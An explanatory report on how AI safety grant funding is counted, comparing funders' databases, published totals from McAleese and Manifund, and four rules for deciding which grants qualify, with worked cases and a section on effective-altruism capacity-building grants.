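# Deciding which grants count as AI safety funding

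## Grant records and the existing counts of AI safety money

AI safety is the field concerned with preventing harm from artificial intelligence, particularly from systems more capable than today's. AI companies and governments fund some of the work, but much of what is done outside the companies depends on grants from foundations and individual donors. For about a decade, people in the field have added up these grants to learn how much money it receives and from whom. Sebastian Farquhar's count for the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to do the most good, came to about $9 million for 2017. Anyone making such a count has to code each grant, meaning assign it to a category, to decide whether to include it. The published totals differ partly because people code grants differently.

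Published figures for one funder's AI safety grants in a single year can differ by more than a factor of three. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder in the recent counts and gives away mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety research at roughly $50 million. Stephen McAleese's overview of AI safety funding, published in 2023 and updated in January 2025, gives $63.6 million for the same year. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million.

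All three figures could be correct. Berger was describing only research projects. The $168 million also covers security and field-building (the training, fellowships, events and career support that bring people into a field), and it includes all commitments, published or not. McAleese used the public grants database as it was when he looked.

These counts often report the total, which is the sum of all grants coded as AI safety for a given period and list of funders, and the largest donor's share of that total. In McAleese's figures for 2024, the largest donor gave $63.6 million of the $111.2 million total, or 57%. Adding a category of grants always raises the total, but it raises that donor's share only if the donor gave a larger fraction of the new category than of the old total.

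The largest donor is also harder to identify than it seems. Counts usually put Coefficient Giving in the numerator when calculating the largest donor's share, but it increasingly advises other donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $200 million across all causes in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, the Tuna and Moskovitz foundation. Moskovitz now also gives through funds that have their own rows in the tables.

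### What a grant record holds

Counts of AI safety money start from entries in funders' databases. Open Philanthropy's *Global Aid Policy* page is unrelated to AI but follows the standard form. Each entry has a title, recipient, focus area, amount and date. The focus area is the funder's own programme heading for the grant. The title often serves as the statement of purpose and may be very short, such as "Center for Global Development — General Support (2025)", for $1.5 million. General support means that the recipient may spend the money on anything it does, so the title identifies the organisation but doesn't show what work the grant pays for.

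Some funders publish more detail. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists a 2026 grant of $150,000 with a term of 12 (presumably months), a funding area ("Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance") and a purpose line describing core support for a series of dialogues that bring scientists together on mitigating risks from AI. Public records rarely offer much more than this. This one leaves out the application, the budget and the grantmaker's reasons, so anyone coding the grant has to find these elsewhere or do without.

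The reasons for grants used to be easier to find. From 2012 to mid-2025, Coefficient Giving wrote a page with a brief summary for most grants, a practice that its *Our Process for Publishing Grants* describes in the past tense. EA Funds once published reports in which fund managers explained their decisions. Its funds included the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to reduce existential and other long-term risks. According to *EA Funds has a public grants database*, the reports took too much of the managers' time and the database replaced them. Coding recent grants therefore relies more on titles and focus areas than coding older ones did.

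Some grants are missing entirely, too. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* gives three reasons for withholding a grant: danger to a grantee in a hostile country, the risk of helping political opponents prepare, and the grantee's wish for privacy. Since 2023 Open Philanthropy has also omitted most individual recipients' names. Grants generally appear within a few months, but some are held until the grantee announces them, and one entry may cover several similar grants. In 2025 Berger said the database also generally omits money that other donors give on the organisation's advice, and he called the database "an increasingly inaccurate picture of our overall work".

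These gaps can be large. Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* (2025) added up effective-altruist giving across all causes, and a reader replied that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Jacco then adjusted the figures to allow for unpublished grants and warned that they were no longer comparable with earlier years. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) identifies three grants that Coefficient Giving has announced but not entered in the database: $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million to the laboratory Redwood Research; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. They total at least $240 million, about as much as the database listed for all of Coefficient Giving's main AI fund so far in 2026.

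Grant dates cause a less obvious distortion in annual totals. A funder usually records a multi-year grant once, at its full value. McAleese noticed that Open Philanthropy's annual totals fluctuate because of entries such as a five-year, $11 million grant in 2021 to CHAI, an academic centre at Berkeley.

### McAleese's overview

McAleese wanted to show people who might work on AI safety where they could find money. He counted work "focused on reducing risks from advanced AI (AGI) such as existential risks", where AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He chose this focus because he thought such work was more neglected and more important in the long run. He explicitly left out spending on AI's effects on the labour market, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. As a result, he looked mainly at funds connected with effective altruism and at the leading AI companies.

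His definition refers to research, but the grants he listed go somewhat further. His examples for 2023 include $6.9 million in general support for Epoch, which tracks trends in AI, and $245,000 for SERI MATS, a training programme for new researchers. From another fund, he listed $250,000 for the Campaign for Responsible AI. In practice, he counted something closer to "work aimed at the risks of advanced AI" than to research in the strict sense.

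For 2024 his table reads as follows.

| Source | Counted, $ million | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 63.6 | public grants database |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 13.2 | part of $19.86 million in grants |
| LTFF | 4.0 | part of $5.4 million in grants |
| US National Science Foundation, safe learning programme | 10.0 | government programme |
| AI Safety Fund | 3.0 | fund set up by AI companies |
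| Superalignment Fast Grants | 9.9 | OpenAI grants to outside researchers |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 5.0 | estimate from announced programmes |
| Manifund | 1.5 | crowdfunding platform |
| Other | 1.0 | |
| **Total** | **111.2** | |

SFF, which mainly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the LTFF both support other causes too, so McAleese counted only the part he judged to be AI safety, about two-thirds of SFF's funding and three-quarters of the LTFF's. He also tried to avoid counting money twice. About half of the LTFF's income came from Open Philanthropy, so in his annual chart he subtracted Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's own figure. The National Science Foundation row may also count money twice, since Open Philanthropy had supplied $5 million of that programme's planned $20 million over two years and the table shows no deduction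 for it.

McAleese's $111.2 million total excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which he estimated separately by multiplying team size by typical salary and doubling the result to cover overheads. For OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Conjecture together, he got $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The total also excludes academic research that his main funders did not already support. His guess for that was about $1 million a year, with a range of $220,000 to $64 million. The answer depends on what one counts as safety research at a university. One reader of the original version projected $189 million for 2024, including $30 million for the companies and $20 million for a new UK government taskforce.

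### The Bulletin and Trace

McAleese's figures are now history. The current picture comes from Manifund, a platform on which donors fund projects in public, which in 2026 began to publish the Bulletin, a regularly updated digest of funders, and a database called Trace. The Bulletin is a guide for applicants, donors and would-be grantmakers, and it prints no grand total. Its edition of 1 November 2026 has these rows:

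| Funder | What it is | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | largest grantmaker in the field | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | adviser to major donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | pooled fund, UK and Sweden | not given | 100 |
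| SFF | Tallinn's fund, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | shared grant rounds for several funders | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | multi-donor fund | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | science foundation | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | training organisation that also makes grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | programme of a German foundation | not given | about 10 |
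| Manifund | public funding platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | successor to the LTFF | 1.2 | 4 |

The 2025 column adds up to about $566 million, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for 72%. Both figures are uncertain because they depend on Manifund's count of $409 million for Coefficient Giving. That count combines $324.3 million from the Navigating Transformative AI Fund with $85.0 million from the GCR Opportunities Fund, where GCR stands for global catastrophic risks in general. The GCR figure was $97.0 million until shortly before 1 October 2026, and Manifund infers that Coefficient Giving re-dates or reclassifies grants after publishing them.

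The Bulletin is meant to count only AI safety giving, but the SFF row appears to be the fund's entire giving for 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which classified recipients based on their websites, put the AI portion at 86% of $34 million. Manifund acknowledges that some money may also appear twice, because AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund's platform.

The 2026 column is even less reliable, since it mixes targets, announced commitments and part-year figures extrapolated to twelve months. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is based on a June statement that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, and by November it had not published a list of them. The summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) listed Longview at $350 million, because Manifund had doubled six months' growth in a running total on Longview's website. The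 November figure of $200 million is a target from a hiring page that Longview has since removed.

McAleese's $111 million for 2024 and the Bulletin's $566 million for 2025 cover different sets of funders, so they don't show that funding grew fivefold. A quarter of McAleese's total came from the National Science Foundation, the AI Safety Fund, OpenAI's fast grants and FLI, which the Bulletin doesn't list, and his table leaves out Longview and Macroscopic. Even for SFF's 2024 grants, McAleese counted $19.86 million, while a chart on SFF's homepage, which Manifund cites, shows $41 million, perhaps because it includes gifts arranged outside the ordinary rounds. For Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, comparing the two lists would imply growth from $63.6 million to $409 million, more than sixfold. Its own series, which uses one definition throughout, rises from $168 million to $351 million,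 a little over double.

Trace instead lists individual grants, which anyone can search or download. In August 2026, *Announcing Trace* reported that the list held $2.8 billion of AI safety funding in over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders. By 1 November, Manifund was reporting $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. These totals cover many years, so they aren't comparable with annual figures. Manifund collects most of the data automatically from funders' sites, and adds US nonprofit tax filings, recipients' own disclosures and an older donations list whose creator warns that he has not fully checked it. Where a funder does not report, Manifund enters a guess and marks it as one. Trace's total for AISTOF is $47 million, of which only 9% is itemised grants.

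The $2.8 billion probably covers AI safety alone, though this is not certain. The announcement describes it that way but gives no breakdown, and the database also holds many grants for animal welfare and other causes, which Manifund copied from the records of Coefficient Giving and EA Funds. McAleese put Open Philanthropy's giving to all causes at about $2.8 billion by the time of his overview, and the organisation directed over $1 billion more in 2025, so by a rough check a total for all causes should be well above $2.8 billion. If the figure was filtered to AI safety, it depends on cause tags that Manifund says AI mostly assigns and may get wrong.

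### Who uses the totals

Applicants use these counts to find funders, which was McAleese's purpose and is one of the Bulletin's. Donors and grantmakers have other uses for them. Coefficient Giving, for example, chooses its causes partly by neglectedness, which Berger explains as getting little attention from others, especially other philanthropists, relative to the cause's importance. Judging how neglected AI safety is requires knowing roughly how much others give, and that amount changes a good deal depending on whether "others" includes the companies' own safety teams or a government science programme.

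New money has raised the demand for these totals. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the launch post for a public database of projects seeking funds, predicts that billions of dollars will reach the field and argues that the field lacks the staff and infrastructure to spend them well. Organisations also use the totals to rank themselves. Longview's hiring page said that moving $200 million in 2026 would make it "the second largest funder in that field". The Bulletin's column for the same year ranks the OpenAI Foundation second, based on an estimate.

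## Four rules for deciding what counts

People who add up AI safety grants mostly decide what to include by one of four rules, or a mixture of them. Under the label rule, a grant counts if the funder files it under an AI safety heading. Under the purpose rule, a grant counts if it aims to reduce the risk that advanced AI will cause harm on a global scale (catastrophic risk) or threaten humanity's survival or long-term future (existential risk). Under the activity rule, a grant counts only if it pays for AI safety work, and the strictest version includes only technical research. Under the all-harms rule, a grant counts if it is meant to reduce any harm from AI, including extinction, biased software, surveillance and lost jobs.

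A single table can mix these rules. Manifund's Bulletin aims to cover only giving focused on AI safety, which is close to the purpose rule. But for Coefficient Giving, Manifund adds up everything under two of the funder's own headings. Its estimate for the OpenAI Foundation starts from a programme called AI resilience, which covers biological threats, cyber threats, the safety of AI models and AI's impact on young people. The purpose rule would probably exclude the work on young people.

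### The label rule

A coder using the label rule chooses which of a funder's headings count as AI safety, then adds up every grant under them. Manifund gets its 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving by filtering two fund pages by year, which gives 189 grants in the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and 43 in the GCR Opportunities Fund. The work takes minutes, and two people using the same headings on the same day will get the same answer.

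The heading can also reflect things that outsiders don't know, because a funder has usually read a proposal and talked to the recipient before filing a grant, while a coder may see only a title. If the title is "General Support", the heading may be the only public clue to what the funder thought it was paying for. The rule also limits the influence of the coder's own opinions. A coder who thinks policy work is useless can't quietly drop a policy grant that the funder filed under AI.

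Funders' labels change over time. The Packard Foundation has made two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the scientists' dialogues mentioned earlier. It filed the 2025 grant, for $300,000, under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant, for $150,000, under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Neither heading mentions AI, so a search for AI headings would miss both. Adding "Special Initiatives" to the search would catch the 2025 grant, but it would also bring in Packard's other grants under that heading and still miss the 2026 grant.

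Funders also rename or replace whole programmes. Open Philanthropy's heading for this work was "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and Coefficient Giving now has a fund called Navigating Transformative AI. According to Manifund, Schmidt Sciences has renamed its AI safety research "Science of Trustworthy AI", and the old programme page no longer works. A coder who searched for "safety" might conclude that the programme had ended.

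A new name can also change how much of a fund counts. McAleese counted only part of the LTFF's grants. In August 2026 EA Funds closed the LTFF and opened the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the new fund's main focus as technical AI safety and AI governance. Biosecurity and nuclear work is eligible for now only where it overlaps with AI. The fund may also make a small minority of its grants on matters such as digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems have experiences. A label coder would probably count all of the new fund's grants, including that minority.

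The total under a heading can change even when the heading doesn't. The GCR Opportunities Fund's 2025 total fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in two weeks, and the public pages don't show whether Coefficient Giving changed the dates of some grants or their headings. New dates would move money from one year to another without changing a count over several years. New headings could take the money out of the AI safety count, or move it to the main AI fund, where Manifund's combined figure would still include it.

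Late publication has the opposite effect. In the summer, Manifund listed 226 Coefficient grants for 2025, worth about $400 million. By November, the same method gave 232 grants worth $409 million, because Coefficient was still adding grants to the 2025 lists.

Defenders of the rule say most of this can be handled by saving a dated copy of the records and keeping a list of old headings with their replacements. Comparing two saved copies would show which grants had left the GCR Opportunities Fund and whether they had appeared elsewhere.

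A coder with good records still has to decide which headings to accept. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund that supports work outside Coefficient's dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. It lists advanced AI and bioengineering as the fund's main concerns and includes projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. Manifund counts all $85.0 million from this fund, about a fifth of its figure for Coefficient. Another coder could apply the same rule only to the AI fund and count none of that money.

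### The purpose rule

Under the purpose rule, the coder classifies a grant by why it was made, regardless of its heading. The coder can start with the purpose line, then read anything else the funder has written about the grant. For general support, the coder may have to rely on the recipient's mission. Because many grants have more than one aim, the coder also needs to decide whether reducing catastrophic risk has to be the only aim, the main aim or just one of them.

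Funders sometimes sort their own grants by purpose. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists all the grants the funder had made "at least in part" for their hoped-for impact on AI governance. "At least in part" is the loosest of the possible thresholds, and the list covers only governance. McAleese's definition also depends on purpose, since he wanted research aimed at the risks of advanced AI. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* applies the idea to organisations, defining the sector as those that "seek to mitigate extreme AI-related risks" through private philanthropy.

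The best argument for the rule is that it measures what these funders are trying to support. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations. According to Manifund, the project automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. When a donor with the same goal is judging how neglected the problem is, it makes little difference whether other people's money goes to a laboratory, a think tank or a training course.

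Campos and Schiff give another reason to look at aims. They compare people working on extreme risk with those working on AI ethics, a field concerned with matters such as bias, transparency and accountability. Both groups may worry about privacy, manipulation, misinformation and lost jobs, and both may favour independent audits of AI systems. The extreme-risk group differs in its focus on threats such as biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control. Two grants for audits could therefore have the same budget and differ only in why the funder made them. Campos and Schiff also warn that any broad contrast between the communities misdescribes many of the people and organisations in them, which is a reason to judge each grant separately.

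Judging each grant requires inferring intent, and the records give little evidence of it. Packard's purpose line for 2025 gives only the name of the dialogues. Its line for 2026 includes the phrase "mitigating risks from AI" without specifying which risks. Applicants also know what a fund is for and have good reason to describe their projects in its terms. Anyone applying to Project Tailwind will mention catastrophic risk, whether or not they otherwise think about it much.

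It is also unclear whose intent should decide whether a grant counts. Open Philanthropy said that relatively few people working on AI governance shared its focus on outcomes from transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some of its grants may therefore have paid people who had other goals. A coder who goes by the funder's purpose would count those grants, but one who goes by the recipient's might not.

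Coders who prefer the purpose rule can reply that the funder chose to spend the money, so its reason should decide whether the grant counts. If the funder published no reason, they can mark the grant as unclear and give the total as a range. This is slower than copying headings, and careful people will still disagree about some grants. But a donor judging neglectedness may well prefer a rough estimate of the money given for safety reasons to an exact sum of everything under a particular heading. The argument is weaker for tracking one funder's spending over time, because a stable label is enough for that.

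### The activity rule

A coder using the activity rule looks at what the money buys and ignores the heading and the motive. A salary for someone studying how to keep AI systems under control counts, but the strictest version of the rule excludes conferences, scholarships and policy papers. Berger's figure of roughly $50 million for technical AI safety research in 2024 is this kind of count.

A reader who commented on McAleese's overview reached a version of the rule by questioning its definition of AI safety. McAleese had described AI safety as the field concerned with preventing negative outcomes from AI. The reader objected that AI safety is only one branch of research and development within that effort, and suggested calling the whole effort "AI risk mitigation", which would also include policy work, campaign groups, information security, cryptography and companies building protections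 against misuse.

The reader counted field-building, education, outreach and grantmaking as AI safety when they served the research. Under this rule, a workshop for students would count and a policy institute wouldn't, whereas a coder who accepts only technical research would drop both. The reader wanted a narrow definition, but not because research deserved more of the money. In the same comment, the reader suspected that other kinds of mitigation would be more effective than research for most people outside the leading AI companies.

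The activity rule's main advantage is that it gives the coder a point at which to stop counting. McAleese had to decide where to stop when he tried to estimate how much universities contribute. Effective-altruist spending on AI safety includes training, and universities also train people in subjects such as mathematics and computer science. If a course that prepares someone for safety research counts, it is hard to justify excluding the degree that came before it. McAleese avoided the question by counting only academics' safety research, and leaving out any that effective-altruist funders already supported.

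The rule also counts useful work whatever the funder's motive. McAleese judged the National Science Foundation's programme by its topics, which he took to include interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and robustness to inputs designed to fool the model. A government agency can fund such research because it wants reliable software in hospitals or cars, but the findings might still help with more dangerous systems. A coder who classified grants by purpose and required a stated concern with catastrophe would exclude this money.

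But the strict version misses much of what funders consider essential. If donors spent ten times as much on training new researchers, a research-only total wouldn't change until someone paid those researchers to do research. General support is also hard to count, because the coder has to find out how the recipient divides its time and then count a fraction of the grant, a practice known as apportionment.

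Even the boundary of technical research is uncertain. McAleese's range for academic work is wide because the low end includes only academics connected with effective altruism, while the high end also includes others. Much of the work by these other academics is on transparency, robustness and safe training methods, and people disagree about how relevant it is to highly capable AI.

The narrow figure is a fair measure of research funding, but it is misleading when quoted as the total for AI safety. Coefficient Giving has published both kinds of figure for 2024, and the wider one makes the narrower one easier to interpret.

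### The all-harms rule

Under the all-harms rule, the coder counts any grant meant to reduce harm from AI, however large or small that harm could be. Neither McAleese nor Manifund uses it as a general rule, and it would bring in the work on fairness, jobs and similar concerns that McAleese left out. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed research, supports this broader meaning. It finds that AI safety research already addresses a wide range of risks across the life of an AI system, and it proposes treating the subject as part of technological safety in general. The review covers research rather than grants and doesn't dismiss existential risk, but its argument also applies to grants, since a total that covers only catastrophic risk would leave out part of the field. The objection is that a donor worried about catastrophe would learn very little from the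 broader total, because a large increase in spending on one harm could hide a fall in spending on another. Supporters can answer by publishing a separate subtotal for each kind of harm.

### Five cases under the four rules

Two Open Philanthropy grants show how far the rules agree. In 2017 the funder recommended $30 million in general support for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. *OpenAI General Support* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership and a board seat through which it could influence safety, although most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI. Two years later it recommended $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the initial focus as AI and security, and the reasons include the danger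 of accidents and arms races.

The other three cases involve much less money. Open Philanthropy's *Arb Research Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records $5,000 for a consultancy to update its 2023 survey of the field's research agendas. Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University Software Engineering LLM Benchmark* records $1,045,620 for a test of how well AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) do software engineering. Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*, dated May 2024, is a second entry for the same money, so anyone combining the two sites' records has to remove one. The fifth case is Packard's pair of grants for the dialogues.

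For the table, the label rule counts only grants under headings that name AI, the purpose rule uses the funder's stated reasons, and the activity rule counts only grants for technical research.

| Grant | Funder's heading | Label | Purpose | Activity | All-harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, $30 million, 2017 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Yes | Yes | No, except for an unknown fraction | Yes |
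| CSET, $55 million, 2019 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Arb Research, $5,000, 2024 | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Princeton, $1,045,620, 2024 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Packard's dialogues, $450,000, 2025 and 2026 | Special Initiatives; Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance | No | Unclear | No | Yes |

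The verdicts in the label column are the clearest because anyone can check a heading. Only Arb's verdict could change, from "no" to "yes", if a coder accepts the capacity-building heading, as Manifund now accepts the GCR Opportunities Fund. As it stands, the rule excludes a review of AI safety research and includes a software-engineering test.

The purpose of the OpenAI and CSET grants is clear only because Open Philanthropy published long explanations. A coder who saw only a title and an amount would have had little reason to think that general support for an AI developer was meant to reduce catastrophic risk. The purpose of Arb's grant can be inferred fairly safely from the subject of its review and the funder's heading, which mentions catastrophic risk.

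Packard's case needs more research, because a coder would have to find out which risks the scientists discuss. The Princeton entry doesn't explain how the test reduces risk. It mentions a call for benchmarks of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks, and refers to risk only in the name of the focus area. A coder could treat that name as evidence of purpose, but that would amount to applying the label rule.

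The activity column is the most sensitive to how strictly the coder applies the rule. CSET is a clear "no" if only technical research counts, but a coder who also accepts policy analysis adds $55 million. Whether Arb's survey of research is itself research is a judgment call, but only $5,000 depends on it. Princeton is harder to code because the same test can warn people about what agents can do and give developers a target. The terms of OpenAI's grant don't identify which dollars paid for safety work.

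Three of the rules give nearly the same dollar total. The label rule gives $86.0 million, the purpose rule between $85.0 million and $86.5 million, and the all-harms rule between $85.5 million and $86.5 million. These totals are close because all three rules count the two largest grants. The strict activity rule gives at most about $1.05 million, excluding whatever fraction of the OpenAI money one assigns to safety. These cases are not a representative sample, and the all-harms and purpose totals would differ much more on a list with more money for ethics work.

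### What the rules disagree about

The purpose rule and the all-harms rule differ in which harms they cover. Any grant that passes the purpose rule also passes the all-harms rule, because catastrophic harm is a kind of harm, so the dispute is only over grants that pass only the all-harms rule. Better records wouldn't settle it, because two people could know everything about a grant to study biased hiring software and still disagree about whether to count it.

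The activity and purpose rules differ on whether indirect work counts. Open Philanthropy considered good advice to policymakers one of the most promising ways to reduce the risks from AI, and someone who shares that view will see little reason to count a laboratory but not CSET. However, there is no agreed limit on how many steps may separate the money from the reduction in risk. A mathematics degree is several steps away, and a training course in AI safety is perhaps two.

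The rules also differ in whether they go by intent or effect. The purpose rule goes by intent, and in practice so does the label rule, since a funder usually files a grant before it knows the results. The activity rule comes closer to effect because the coder looks at what the money paid for, but it counts a failed research project as much as a successful one. A coder who went strictly by effect might have to exclude research that everyone else regards as safety work. One of McAleese's readers suspected that some of this research, including interpretability, makes AI more useful and so increases the danger.

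Funders do try to assess the effects of their grants, but only after making them. Open Philanthropy planned a deeper review at the end of OpenAI's three-year grant to consider, among other things, whether OpenAI seemed to be reducing the risks from advanced AI. Someone compiling a total for 2017 would have had to classify the grant years before that review, based only on the funder's intentions and OpenAI's work up to then.

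## Effective-altruism community building and training programmes

AI safety courses and fellowships often share a budget heading with grants to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Some members work on AI risk, and others on global poverty, animal welfare or pandemics. Counting the whole heading as AI safety funding would therefore include money for the general movement, but excluding it would leave out many of the programmes that train AI safety researchers.

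### What the grants pay for

Coefficient Giving's open call for "capacity-building" projects covers training and mentorship, events, groups, coworking spaces, media, online infrastructure and career advice, according to Manifund. Older grants include $8,875,000 from Open Philanthropy to the Centre for Effective Altruism for a coworking space in Harvard Square. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave $3 million in general support to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and an event venue called Lighthaven. Longterm Wiki, a website that copies funders' grant records, lists a March 2023 grant of $687,589 under *Global Challenges Project — General Support*. The funded projects included a summer programme for leaders of effective-altruism groups and a scheme pairing new members with experienced ones.

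None of these grants is specifically for AI safety, but other recipients focus on it. MATS, which McAleese listed under its earlier name, SERI MATS, offers seminars and mentored independent research. Open Philanthropy reported in its review of 2024 that MATS was training more than 100 aspiring AI safety researchers a year. BlueDot Impact runs online courses, and ML4Good runs AI safety bootcamps.

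Some programmes fall between the two groups. Pivotal Research received £686,000 (about $866,000) from Open Philanthropy for fellowships in which students research topics related to global catastrophic risks. The Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago pays students to research AI and other existential risks over the summer. According to Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*, its money came from a call for projects that build capacity to address risks from transformative AI, though some of the students may study something else.

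Several of the general organisations have moved towards AI. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that grew out of effective altruism, announced in 2025 that it would focus on AGI. EA Funds replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a fund for transformative AI in 2026. The Centre for Effective Altruism has kept a broader remit, and in November 2026 it was looking for someone to run its EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the movement itself.

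BlueDot's grant descriptions changed quickly. In August 2024, Open Philanthropy gave it $2,468,511 over two years and described its courses as helping people increase the impact of their careers, according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*. By June 2025, according to Good Ventures, BlueDot's mission was to build "the workforce needed to safely navigate transformative AI", and its new grant was $25,649,888 over three years. That is about seven times as much per year. The wording may have changed more than the work did, because Open Philanthropy's review of 2024 had already described BlueDot's courses as covering the potential effects of AI.

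Even BlueDot makes grants for biosecurity as well as AI safety, and in November 2026 all ten projects on its list of work it wanted someone to take on were in biosecurity. By then it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all in 2026. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, with a grant to support it. A coder who counts both Coefficient's grants to BlueDot and BlueDot's grants to individuals may count the same dollars twice.

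### How the heading changed

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave the Centre for Effective Altruism $2,756,250 as part of its work on "growing and empowering the EA community". A committee for effective-altruism support set the amount, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2019)*. The team that made such grants was once called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future should be a priority.

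By early 2023, Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions referred to the community focused on reducing global catastrophic risk. By spring 2024, the heading was Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* describes the aim as increasing the number of people who try to prevent catastrophes, "with a special focus on biosecurity and risks from advanced AI".

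Open Philanthropy had a separate effective-altruism programme for global health and wellbeing. In 2024 the programme funded groups in Spain, Norway and elsewhere that raise money for effective charities, and others that give career advice. Because the funder had separated some of its effective-altruism grants by cause, the catastrophic-risk heading is a better guide to a grant's purpose than the words "effective altruism".

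The new name, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, also appears on older grants. Open Philanthropy's database uses it for the Centre for Effective Altruism's $26 million general support grant from 2022, and Longterm Wiki's copies of 2023 records show it above text that still uses the older wording. Anyone who sorts the database by focus area will therefore see a catastrophic-risk grant where the original description may have referred to a community.

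Open Philanthropy's calls for applications under the heading *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* also changed. In spring 2024 they covered fellowships for university organisers, translation of web content and projects that engage young people. By mid-2025 the first call listed was for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI. Over the same period the running total under that heading rose from more than $350 million to more than $500 million.

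### What the GCR Opportunities Fund contains

The GCR Opportunities Fund now covers much of the work once funded under the capacity-building heading, and the capacity-building team's director, Eli Rose, leads it. Coefficient Giving says the fund supports academic research and fellowships, field-building and community support, and career development for students and professionals. All three kinds of work can support AI safety, but none is limited to it. In March 2026, Coefficient invited applications for programmes and events on effective altruism, biosecurity, forecasting and other subjects, according to a notice from CSDE (2026), a demography centre at the University of Washington.

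The GCR fund doesn't cover the same set of grants as the old heading. Its page gives a total of more than 250 grants and $400 million, whereas the old heading had passed 1,310 grants and $500 million by mid-2025. Coefficient may have moved some grants to its AI fund or stopped listing small ones. If it moved AI training grants to the AI fund, the $85.0 million that Manifund counts from the GCR fund for 2025 would be less related to AI than the grants under the old heading were.

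Ten grants from spring 2025 give some idea of what the funder was supporting just before the reorganisation. The amounts come from Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Global Catastrophic Risks"*.

| Grant, March to June 2025 | Amount | Sign of an AI purpose |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact, general support | $25,649,888 | Mission |
| FAR.AI, AI field-building | $6,650,000 | Title |
| PIBBSS, AI safety summer fellowship | $1,686,290 | Title |
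| ML4Good, AI safety bootcamps | $954,911 | Title |
| Non-Trivial, exit grant | $916,374 | None in the entry |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, summer fellowship | $350,000 | Recipient's name |
| Epistea, AI safety conference | $326,630 | Title |
| University of Chicago, Existential Risk Laboratory | $244,728 | Partial |
| Successif, AI safety management consulting | $227,000 | Title |
| Atlas Computing, research exploration | $100,000 | None in the entry |

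The ten grants total $37.1 million, and the seven with a clear sign of an AI purpose make up 97% of that amount. Without BlueDot, the share is 89%. But the list covers only four months and includes no general grant to the effective-altruism movement. Adding one as large as the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2022 grant would cut the AI share from 97% to 57%.

Some of the older spending in the GCR Opportunities Fund has little connection to AI. Longterm Wiki describes a May 2024 grant that helped the Centre for Effective Altruism pay the costs of separating from its parent organisation, and Coefficient now lists that grant under the fund. A coder who applied Manifund's method to 2024 would count those administrative costs as AI safety funding.

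### AI safety work filed as community building

The opposite error also occurs. In November 2024, Open Philanthropy filed Arb Research's $5,000 review of AI safety agendas under capacity building. The heading makes some sense, since a survey of who is working on what helps newcomers and funders understand the field.

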